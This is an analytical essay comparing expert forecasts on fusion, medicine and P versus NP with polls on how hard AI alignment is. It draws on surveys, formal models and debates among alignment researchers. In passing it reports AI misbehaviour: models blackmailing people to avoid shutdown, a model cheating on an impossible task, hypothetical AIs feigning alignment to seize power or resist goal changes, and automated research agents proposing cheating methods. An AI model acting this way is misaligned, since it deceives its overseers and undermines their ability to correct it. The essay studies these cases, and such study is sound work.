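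People outside the companies mostly give later dates. According to heise, experts from Germany's national academies expected in 2024 that commercial use would take at least another 20 years, and most of them called some startups' promise of 10 to 15 years unrealistic. By February 2025, 248 people had answered *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* (2016) on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter a prediction. Their median was 2040, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2033 to 2053.

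| Respondents | Endpoint | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies (FIA, 2025) | Own power on the grid | 76% by 2035 |
| Companies (FIA, 2025) | First plant on the grid | 53% by 2035 |
| Companies (FIA, 2025) | First commercially viable plant | 34% by 2035 |
| German academies' experts (2024) | Commercial use | At least 20 years away |
| Metaculus forecasters (2025) | First 100-megawatt plant | Median 2040 |

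Part of the gap between the companies and the academies comes from their different endpoints. The academies were talking about commercial use, and when the FIA asked companies about a commercially viable plant, the share choosing 2035 or earlier fell from 53% to 34%. The rest of the gap need not be bias. Companies know things about their own machines that outsiders don't, and people who already expected fusion soon are more likely to found a fusion company. The clearest sign that having a stake affects the answers is the difference between 76% and 53%, because largely the same companies answered both questions.

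Some dates given in surveys are policy requests rather than forecasts. In Fusion for Energy's *Stakeholder Survey Analysis* (2025), private companies and some of their suppliers argued that Europe should build its demonstration plant sooner than the 2050s, the date in the official roadmap. A reader who collected their dates alongside forecasts would mistake them for predictions of when the plant will be built.

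The FIA's results over time are also hard to interpret. The Engineer reported that 71% of companies in 2021 thought fusion could reach the grid in the 2030s. The 2026 edition surveyed 56 companies, and 71% expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026), which gives these figures, describes the timeline as unchanged. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares the same two surveys and reports that confidence has grown. Confidence may also have fallen, since World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* gives the 2025 share as 84%. However, that figure was for any electricity on the grid, and the 2026 figure may be for commercial electricity only.

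The end of the 2030s was five years closer in 2026, so even an unchanged 71% would mean a shorter expected wait, as with Kruskal's fixed date for P versus NP. The respondents had also changed, because the number of companies had more than doubled and firms that give up on fusion leave the survey.

### Reading a probability from investments

Instead of asking anyone, Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fusion Too Late?*, a working paper from an energy research centre at MIT, inferred a probability from how much money has gone into fusion. They treat the investment as a simple bet. Investors put in an amount *I*. With probability *p* fusion succeeds and is worth *V*, and otherwise they get nothing. If the bet is fair, *I* = *pV*, so

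*p* = *I* / *V*.

*V* is the amount fusion would save by 2100, estimated with a detailed model of Europe's energy system. *I* is the total public and private investment since 2010, projected forward. If fusion arrives in 2035 at a mid-range cost, the savings are worth about €253 billion and the investment about €42 billion, which gives *p* ≈ 17%. Most of the 2035 scenarios give a *p* below 20%.

The implied probability *p* changes whenever *V* does, even if investors' beliefs stay the same. If fusion plants turn out to be cheap, the savings rise to almost €2 trillion and the same €42 billion implies a probability of about 2%. If fusion arrives only in 2050, the savings shrink so much that the implied probability approaches 100%. Spitzer and colleagues take this to mean that investors expect success by 2050 at the latest. A simpler explanation is that late fusion is worth little in the model,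 so even a modest investment implies a high probability of success.

The formula also assumes that investors receive all the savings, but most would go to people who pay for energy. If investors expected to keep a quarter of €253 billion, the same investment would imply a probability of 66%.

Spitzer and colleagues warn that their "below 20%" figure does not measure technical feasibility. (Spitzer also works at the fusion company Marvel Fusion.) The contrast between that figure and the 53% of companies that expect a plant on the grid by 2035 shows that investment is small compared with what fusion could be worth to Europe. Doubt about the technology is only one possible reason, so the contrast doesn't show that investors privately disbelieve what the companies tell them.

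### What counts as success against a disease

Medicine has better tests than fusion because the organisers of a clinical trial normally have to name its primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the treatment worked, before they see the data. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021) asked 137 cancer specialists how likely it was that trials then under way in their own specialty would achieve their primary outcomes.

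The specialists gave an average probability of 34%, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded. Their individual forecasts were poor, with a mean Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The specialists knew roughly how often cancer trials succeed but could hardly tell which ones would. Publishing only the average would have made them look much better informed than they were.

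Each forecast was about the outcome chosen for that trial, and a different choice can reverse the answer. Miller and colleagues (2007) gave women with advanced breast cancer a standard chemotherapy drug, either alone or with bevacizumab, which restricts a tumour's blood supply. Adding bevacizumab doubled the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A specialist who had predicted that bevacizumab would work would have been right about tumour growth but, on this trial's evidence, wrong about survival. The US regulator approved this use in 2008 and withdrew its approval in 2011, after further trials found a smaller delay in tumour growth and still no improvement in survival.

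Tumour growth served here as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcomes patients care about because it gives results sooner. A treatment can improve a surrogate without helping patients. It may change the measurement without changing the process that causes the harm, slow that process too little or too late to matter, or have side effects that cancel the benefit.

A drug for Alzheimer's disease can do what it was designed to do in the brain without helping patients much. People with the disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and several drugs remove it. Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) found that lecanemab cleared most of the amyloid in patients with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, these patients still got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for patients on a placebo. Bateman, Smith and colleagues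 (2023) reported two trials in which gantenerumab lowered amyloid by a similar amount but did not significantly slow patients' decline. An expert could therefore be very confident that a new drug will clear amyloid, unsure whether it will slow the decline and almost certain that it won't stop it. If a poll asked that expert how likely the drug is to "work", the answer would depend on which of these outcomes the expert had in mind.

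With HIV, "cure" can mean that no virus capable of multiplying remains in the body, or that the virus remains but the patient can control it without drugs. The second definition also has to specify how long that control must last. A child in Mississippi had no detectable virus for more than two years after stopping treatment, and many people called this a cure until the virus returned in 2014.

### Stages, tests and money

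The FIA asked separately about a company's own plant, the first plant on the grid and the first commercially viable one, so readers can see that the same companies are much more confident about some stages than others. A single question about "fusion" would have produced one intermediate number. Each stage on the grid also has a test that the respondents don't control, because a grid operator can measure what a plant supplies. Similarly, a trial's organisers can't change its primary outcome after a disappointing result without other people noticing.

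Fusion surveys are weaker at stating the conditions that forecasts depend on, especially funding. Tammy Ma, who directs a fusion institute at the laboratory that runs NIF, told Gizmodo that fusion is worth pursuing whether it takes "a decade or five", and that progress will be proportional to funding. Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of the startup Terra Fusion, said that the early optimistic dates had assumed steady funding, which never came. If so, a forecaster who said in 1985 that fusion was 20 years away, given enough money, was not necessarily wrong about the engineering. But nobody can check this unless the forecaster said in advance how much money would be enough.

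The companies in the 2025 survey estimated that together they would need more than $77 billion to bring all their plants to market, eight times what the industry had received so far. But the survey asked them for dates without specifying whether to assume they would get this money. Two companies with identical views of the engineering could answer 2032 and 2045 because one expects to raise the money and the other doesn't. If the survey asked each company for two dates, one assuming full funding and one assuming current funding, the answers would show how much of the wait the company attributes to money and how much to the difficulty of fusion.

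## Why the question has no fixed meaning for alignment

The stages of fusion come in order, since a plant that sells cheap electricity must already produce more than it consumes. The goals that researchers call "alignment" have no such order. Developers could reach some without the others, so an expert can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another.

### Four definitions and the cases that divide them

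In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Stuart Russell compared machines that optimise a badly chosen objective to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". ESPAI bases its alignment question on this wording. By this definition, developers have solved the problem when people can give a machine a goal and get the result they had in mind, including the parts they forgot to mention.

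In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, so an AI could still make mistakes even if alignment were solved. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them is aligned, even though the owner prefers oranges.

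Other people define success by the outcome they want to avoid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at everything) with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. On this view, any way of avoiding extinction counts as success.

The most demanding definition covers only AI far more capable than people. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the goal as a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it. By this definition, developers would have solved alignment if they could rely on such a system even where nobody can check its work.

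The first three definitions give different verdicts on simple cases:

| Case | People get what they want | The AI tries to do what its operator wants | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An obedient AI helps its owner release a deadly virus | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| An AI does everything its owner wants while it waits for a chance to seize power | Passes so far | Fails | Passes so far |
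| Governments stop anyone from building superintelligence | Still unsolved | Still unsolved | Passes |

Real systems raise the same difficulty. The model that kept cheating on AISI's impossible task avoided catastrophe, since it caused no damage, but it wasn't trying to do what its testers wanted. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that an AI that took over the world while thinking of it as roleplay would be about as bad as one that meant it. He also said that he doesn't yet know what the distinction between an evil model and a roleplaying one means. Someone who cares only about catastrophe can ignore that distinction, but it matters under Christiano's definition, which depends on what the AI is trying to do.

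The fourth definition divides people who may agree about every existing system. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is positive about current models and very worried about future ones. Quintin Pope, another researcher, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that alignment has been "basically solved". A poll asking "Is alignment solved?" would record opposite answers from them, but not whether they disagree about today's models, about superintelligence, or only about which of the two "alignment" covers.

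Careful speakers say which version of the alignment problem they mean. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) told his audience that he would discuss the version he thinks has the highest stakes. Poll respondents also choose a version, usually without saying which.

### What 44 researchers thought they were answering

Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) records some of these choices. He put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, and 44 answered. Both questions asked for the probability that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, the first because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and the second because AI systems did not do what the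 people deploying them wanted or intended.

The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the individual answers that Bensinger quotes, the lowest pair is 1.9% and 2%, and the highest is 98% and 96%.

Many respondents explained how they had read the questions, and a few gave the number they would have chosen under another reading:

| Question | Answer given | Answer under another reading | What the other reading changes |
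|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 50% | About 15% | Leaves out AI that fails people only because it isn't capable enough |
| Second | 56% | About 38% | Takes "wanted or intended" literally, so an AI that defies a bad owner may improve the future |
| Second | 96% | About 85% | Leaves out disasters caused by deployers who didn't care what happened |
| First | 15% | About 30% | Counts the careful building of the system as part of the research |

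These people changed their answers by 11 to 35 points without changing their minds about AI. Some of the spread between respondents must still be real disagreement. The person who answered 96% would have answered 85% on a narrower reading, and it is hard to imagine a reading that would bring the person who answered 2% close to that. Closer to the middle, nobody can tell disagreement from different readings of the question, because the same person could answer 50% on one reading and 15% on another.

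Comparing the two questions doesn't solve this. Bensinger expected some people to give a higher answer to the second question, because they thought misaligned AI would be dangerous even after an enormous research effort. One respondent did answer 20% and 90%, because they considered enough technical research necessary but not sufficient. Another answered 80% and 70%. Respondents also defined "research" differently. One excluded deployment work and answered 20% to the first question, while another counted failures to apply the research and answered 68%. This difference explains part of the 48-point gap, but their answers don't show how much.

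Each respondent gave one number per question, which depended on both how they interpreted the question and what they believed. To separate the two, a pollster would have to specify several interpretations in advance and either ask everyone about all of them or assign them at random. Bensinger did neither, but he deserves credit for publishing the comments, since most pollsters hide the same confusion in their results.

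The confusion also affects conclusions about how opinion has changed. In 2017 Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the first question in his 2021 survey. Only 11 of the 19 respondents he could compare (58%) did so in 2021. He thought this partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017, though it also made him doubt his original estimate. But the wording had also changed, because the 2017 claim was about the research community failing to solve a technical problem, which can happen even after plenty of research, while the 2021 question was about humanity not doing enough research.

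### What a formal statement settles

An obvious remedy is to replace the word with mathematics. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues did this with a model now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff,

*R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; *θ*),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ₕ and *a*ᵣ are the person's and the machine's actions, and *θ* stands for the person's goals. The person knows *θ*. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible *θ*, and it learns more by watching what the person does. A solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total payoff. This is a well-posed problem, because anyone who accepts the setup must accept the same test of a proposed solution.

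A small version, which the same group published in 2017, shows what one can prove. The machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the person allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. The three options are then worth

E[*U*], 0 and E[max(*U*, 0)].

Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, the machine never loses by asking. For example, suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, while asking is worth 8 because the person blocks the action when it would be worth −20.

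Nobody disputes this result, but it depends on the person deciding well. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *ε*, asking is worth 8(1 − *ε*) − 4*ε* = 8 − 12*ε*. Once *ε* exceeds one third, a machine designed only to serve the person's interests does better by not asking. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such a machine may also ignore a command to shut down if its programmers made mistakes about which goals it should consider possible.

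The model also assumes one person with fixed goals, and it doesn't cover how to train a neural network to behave as the model requires. Two experts could check every line of the proof and agree that it is correct, yet one could give alignment a 10% chance of success and the other 90%, because the proof doesn't show whether these omissions matter and the experts disagree about that.

Experiments can sometimes reveal a problem with an alignment proposal that a proof doesn't. In 2018, Irving and two colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They proved that with perfect play, the judge could get right answers to questions far too hard to check alone. Beth Barnes then tested the idea at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy was to make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither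 debater could find. The honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't point to it, so the judge had no reason to reject the argument. The theorem still holds, but real debaters don't play perfectly, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

### Is alignment a wicked problem?

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Herbert Simon, 1973) lists requirements for a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. Proofs about assistance games meet this requirement, but alignment in Russell's sense does not.

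But Simon thought the boundary could move. An architect designing a house has no complete list of what the client wants and no test for the best design, but can make progress by breaking the task into smaller problems that do have tests, such as the heating or the roof. Alignment researchers do something similar when they test for reward hacking and sycophancy separately.

Simon also warned that people who divide a problem in this way tend to neglect how the parts interact, so a later step can undo an earlier solution. Irving saw this happen at DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks, then trained it on poetry. Its factual answers stayed decent, but it would readily write horrible racist poems.

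Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design, were more pessimistic. Their *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (also 1973) described "wicked" problems such as urban crime and gave ten properties that mark them. Five of these matter most for a poll, and alignment fits them to different degrees depending on the systems in question:

| Property of a wicked problem | Today's models | AI far more capable than people |
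|---|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | Fits | Fits |
| It has no stopping rule, so people stop when they run out of time or money | Fits, since developers stop training a model when they decide it is good enough | Fits |
| No test of a solution is final | Fits partly, since some faults appear in use but a model may recognise a test | Fits, if people can't judge the system's work |
| Every attempt has lasting consequences | Mostly doesn't fit, since developers can retrain or withdraw a model | Fits, if an early failure is irreversible |
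| Every case is essentially unique | Doesn't fit well, since successive models have much in common | Disputed, since experts disagree about whether lessons from weaker models carry over |

Alignment of today's models is therefore only partly a wicked problem, while alignment of superintelligence may be wicked in all five respects. Two of those entries are conditional and one is disputed, so even the classification depends on the beliefs that a poll is supposed to measure.

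Rittel and Webber also argued that formulating a wicked problem already means choosing a kind of solution. If crime is a problem of poverty, the answer is jobs, and if it is a problem of policing, the answer is more officers. Similarly, defining alignment as obedience to an operator excludes the owner with the virus from the problem, while defining it as avoiding catastrophe makes a ban on superintelligence a possible solution. A pollster who fixes one definition for everybody therefore takes a side, even though doing so makes the answers comparable.

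### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The forum user gustaf (2026) published a record of the debate in *Transcript*. The two debaters began by surveying each other. One would state a belief, and the other would hold a hand low or high to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that he expected superalignment to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled high disagreement.

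They were both talking about superintelligence, so the confusion between Hubinger's and Pope's answers does not arise here. But Yudkowsky's statement combines the difficulty of the research with the competence of the institutions that would do it, and does not specify how sure they would need to be of success.

Irving's other statements suggest that whether alignment seems achievable depends heavily on how much certainty is required. He is not an optimist in the everyday sense, since he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development is now. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded to work on the alignment of superintelligence, describes its ideal as a theoretical proof that a method is safe before anyone builds the system, but concedes that people will probably have to settle for much less. It hopes to prove that, given enough training and data, a training method leads to a "tolerably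 low chance of unsafe behavior", and only under assumptions that real systems may not strictly meet. Someone who insists on the ideal could therefore call alignment out of reach, and Resolution's founders would largely agree, while someone who would accept the weaker guarantee could call it hard but possible.

Different standards probably don't explain the whole disagreement. Irving is building an organisation of 40 to 80 people to attempt what Yudkowsky thinks institutions of roughly this kind can't do, so they also seem to disagree about what people in such institutions can achieve.

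Experts might also disagree about how different approaches combine. Resolution says that it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, and according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds. Suppose there are five approaches, each with a 30% chance. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all depend on overcoming the same obstacle, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. Two experts could therefore agree on the definition, the standard and the odds of every approach, and still give overall estimates 53 percentage points apart.

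Irving has a similar dispute with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Irving dates it to blackboard sketches at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By his account, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving expects an abrupt change somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence, with no data from beyond that point. A pollster could ask about this disagreement directly, but rewording a question about "alignment" won't resolve it.

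### P versus NP before 1971

For years, P versus NP was also a loose cluster of questions, so it would be unfair to compare alignment today only with P versus NP as it stands now. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a letter how quickly a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of a given length, and whether it could do much better than trying all the possibilities. In 1965 Jack Edmonds proposed the meaning of "quickly" that the field now uses, and he had to argue that it was sensible.

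Soviet mathematicians were asking whether some problems require *perebor*, or exhaustive search. In 1959 Sergey Yablonsky announced a proof that some do. Others, including Boris Trakhtenbrot, later objected that the formal statement he had proved concerned a different property and did not limit how fast an algorithm could be.

Stephen Cook gave the P versus NP question its modern form in 1971, when he showed that a fast method for one problem in logic would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp added 21 problems with the same property in 1972, and Leonid Levin reached similar results independently in the Soviet Union. These results were clear progress, though they brought nobody much closer to knowing whether P equals NP. Polls in 1965 and 1975 about only the problem's difficulty would not have shown this progress.

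Some researchers, including those at RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hope that AI safety can acquire precise definitions as cryptography did. Designers of codes once patched each scheme after someone broke it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser, now one of RESI's founders, and Silvio Micali defined secrecy to mean, roughly, that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper work out anything useful that they couldn't have worked out without it. The definition was a great success, but it did not cover how long computers take to run a system, and attackers later used those timings to break some well-designed systems.

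Alignment may not follow the same path. Theorists accepted Cook's statement partly because he and Karp proved that many questions people had asked separately must have the same answer. No comparable result connects the four definitions of alignment, and the examples of the virus and the apples show that at least some of them aren't equivalent, so researchers would have to choose between definitions or keep several.

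The choice of definition may matter more now that AI can prove so many precisely stated theorems. *Resolution* suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that machines are not yet as good as the best human researchers at choosing which theorems to prove. If so, once researchers agree on how to state some part of alignment, a solution to that part could soon follow.

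### Asking about the statement itself

A poll could track this kind of progress by giving every respondent the same few written definitions and asking which comes closest to what developers must achieve, with "none of these" as an option. A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents pick the same definition,

*A* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²,

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the shares choosing each one. If four definitions get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, *A* is 0.30. If a later wave gives them 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, *A* rises to about 0.53. "None of these" should count towards the total number of respondents but not towards *A*, since people who reject every definition need not agree with one another.

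People can choose the same sentence and understand it differently, as Bensinger's respondents did. The poll should also describe cases such as the apples, the virus and the AI waiting for its chance, and ask whether each one counts as a failure of alignment. If *A* rises while verdicts on the cases stay as divided as before, respondents agree more on the wording but no more on what it means.

Experts might also agree on a definition because it is convenient. To check this, the pollster could ask: "Suppose a developer had shown that a new system meets the definition you chose. How likely is it that the system would still cause a disaster by pursuing goals that nobody intended?" An expert who answers 40% has chosen a definition that leaves out much of the danger. Finally, each respondent should estimate the difficulty separately for every definition, in random order, including the ones they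 rejected, so that Hubinger's and Pope's estimates, for example, can be compared under the same definition.

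## Why alignment can be partly solved, and what that does to the scale

Experts who agree on a definition of alignment can still disagree about what counts as solving half of it. Developers can remove some of a model's failures, find a method that works only up to a certain level of ability, or complete one step of a longer plan. These partial results can't be measured in a common unit, so a respondent who calls alignment "30% solved" could mean any of them.

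### Three kinds of partial result

Partial progress is easiest to measure as a fraction of failures. In tests, several leading models of early 2025 readily blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, an example of what researchers call agentic misalignment. Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple additions to the training data cut this behaviour to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

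The value of removing a fraction depends on how much harm a single failure does. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, and better training reduces this to once in 10,000. If each failure wastes an hour of someone's time, the developers have removed 90% of the harm. But if one failure is enough for a disaster and the model performs 100,000 tasks, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000,

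which is still above 99.99%.

Combining several partial fixes may help less than it seems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes that many alignment techniques fail in the same ways. If so, a second safeguard may catch few of the failures that the first one misses.

Other methods work well, but only for some systems. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. This may be most of what alignment requires for someone who uses today's chatbots, but it may be worth very little to someone worried about superintelligence.

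A step in a longer plan may achieve nothing unless the later steps succeed. Leike wants to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as people are, then have it work out how to align superintelligence. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of success. Completing the first raises the chance of overall success from 25% to 50%, but if the second then fails, superintelligence is no better aligned than before. Experts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the first step solves half the problem or none of it.

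### How much automated researchers could fix

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured what fraction of known failures AI agents could remove by themselves. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model. They used the results to choose the next method and continued this way for up to 48 hours. They worked on ten failures: sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealed uncertainty, jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads).

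The study scored each method by the "safety headroom" it closed on a benchmark:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and the optimum is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of its headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the study combined with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark at its baseline scored zero overall.

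The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the gains held across at least a modest range of systems.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero after the study excluded ideas that harmed the model's other abilities.

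Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on deception, against 20% for the humans, but this comparison favors the agents. The 20% is an average over six human proposals, while the agents' figure reflects the best of many attempts in each run. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

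"Headroom" here means the gap to a perfect score on the chosen benchmarks. A method could close that gap and still leave a model with faults that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. They did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also left out problems where people can't reliably judge the answer, which many researchers consider the hardest part of alignment.

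Even the requirement to preserve the models' abilities was fairly weak. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten of the best methods, and five of them fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed because these drops were within the margin of error. The agents also had alignment faults. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 39 involved cheating, mostly by training the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, although none of these was reported as a result.

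### Three scales for difficulty

An expert who reads this study might conclude that alignment is easier than they thought, or only that the easy part is easy. Researchers have proposed several scales that could help distinguish these views.

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. People can spread their probability along it instead of choosing a single point. The labels are easy to grasp, but they differ in more than difficulty. Apollo needed an enormous amount of money and labour, whereas P versus NP seems to need ideas that nobody knows how to get by spending more. Nobody knows how hard P versus NP is, also. If a short proof that P ≠ NP appeared next year, people who had rated alignment "as hard as P versus NP" would seem to have rated it easier than they meant.

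*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes Olah's range more precise by asking which techniques would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world profoundly:

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without bad goals |
| 2–3 | Feedback on the model's behaviour, from people and then also from AI |
| 4–5 | Ways to oversee work that people can't check unaided, at level 5 with help from AI researchers |
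| 6 | Oversight that also examines the model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory that predicts misalignment before anyone builds the system |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

This scale can describe both the level that alignment requires and the level that researchers have reached. When GPT-4 was a leading model, the post placed the techniques in use between levels 2 and 3. New techniques raise the level reached, while evidence about how AI systems behave changes estimates of the level required. If a poll's only question is "How difficult is alignment?", it measures beliefs about the level required, but tracking progress also requires knowing the level reached.

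Success at a low level can be misleading. A follow-up post, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, warns of "illusory progress" at levels 8 to 10, where methods that work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. For example, a company spends years learning to prevent deception in systems up to human-level intelligence, then applies the same methods to a more advanced system that has learned to deceive in a subtler way. Until then, the company's record would have looked the same as if alignment were easy.

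Another proposal measures difficulty in time:

ratio = years needed to build AI that people are more than 95% confident is safe / years needed to build AI as things stand.

If artificial general intelligence would take 10 years to build as things stand and 14 years with that level of confidence, the ratio is 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that alignment adds no time. Unlike the ten levels, the ratio can show a small advance directly, since a method that saves one year of safety work reduces it from 1.4 to 1.3.

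But the ratio can also change when the difficulty of alignment doesn't. Suppose better tools cut the time needed to build the AI from 10 years to 2, while making it safe still takes four more years. The ratio rises from 14/10 = 1.4 to 6/2 = 3. The ratio also has no finite value for anyone who thinks alignment is impossible, so a single such respondent makes the poll's mean unusable.

### Hubinger and Leike

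Jan Leike commented on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic. They agree that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody knows how to align superintelligence. They disagree about how reassuring the alignment of current models should be when it comes to aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger argued in November 2025 that success so far is weak evidence about the hard parts of alignment, because developers have not yet faced them. People can still read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable. The misaligned models that researchers have found were also easy to catch, because their bad intentions were visible in their written reasoning. If alignment only required removing faults like these, Hubinger would place its difficulty somewhere between trivial and the steam engine, and would expect developers to succeed.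 He thinks alignment as a whole could well be as hard as Apollo, but doubts that it is quite as hard as P versus NP.

In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources of misalignment:

| Source | Estimate in 2024 | What Hubinger thought in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone makes a model misaligned | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character, or persona | 10–15% | Developers have met only the easy version |
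| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Developers have barely met it |

Hubinger gives a new number only for pretraining, which was the smallest risk to begin with. He expects misaligned personas to become harder to detect. A weak model that misbehaves may imitate science fiction villains, for example by resorting to blackmail. A more capable one could imitate a realistic superintelligence, which would hide its aims better. He worries most about training on tasks such as running a company for years, which rewards gathering resources and influence. A system with long-term goals of its own might then pretend to be aligned to keep its developers from changing those goals.

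Two months later, Leike reported that his team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight on "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is difficult to say which answer is right, and had made little progress. But he thinks people only have to align an automated researcher that they can trust and whose work they can still understand, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, so he expects to reach this goal by gradually improving existing models. On this view, better alignment of today's models is direct progress, because the automated researcher would be only slightly more advanced than they are.

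Hubinger calls this a very good plan but doubts that it would spare people the hard work. Developers would have to align the automated researcher first, which might mean solving some of the hard problems without its help, and a race between companies might leave it too little time to solve the rest. A commenter on Leike's post worried that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human scientists correct one another partly because they make different ones. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did tend to produce similar ideas, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. This did little harm there, because benchmarks could show whether the technique worked.

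Experts can draw very different conclusions from the same success if they disagree about how likely it would have been if alignment were hard. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that if it is easy, today's models had a 95% chance of being well aligned. If they had an 80% chance even when alignment is hard, seeing well-aligned models raises the probability of "easy" from 50% to only 54%. If they had a 30% chance, the probability rises to 76%. Hubinger's argument resembles the 80% case. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is closer to the 30% case, arguing that today's AI has already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

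Hubinger wants to study training on long tasks using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. If such training rarely produced power-seeking, or if researchers could reliably detect and cure it, he would have reason to become more optimistic. If the models learned to hide their aims from every test, Leike would also have reason to worry, because his plan depends on knowing which model to trust. Leike should also become less optimistic if simple fixes stop working as developers scale up training, or if automated researchers make serious errors that human experts overlook.

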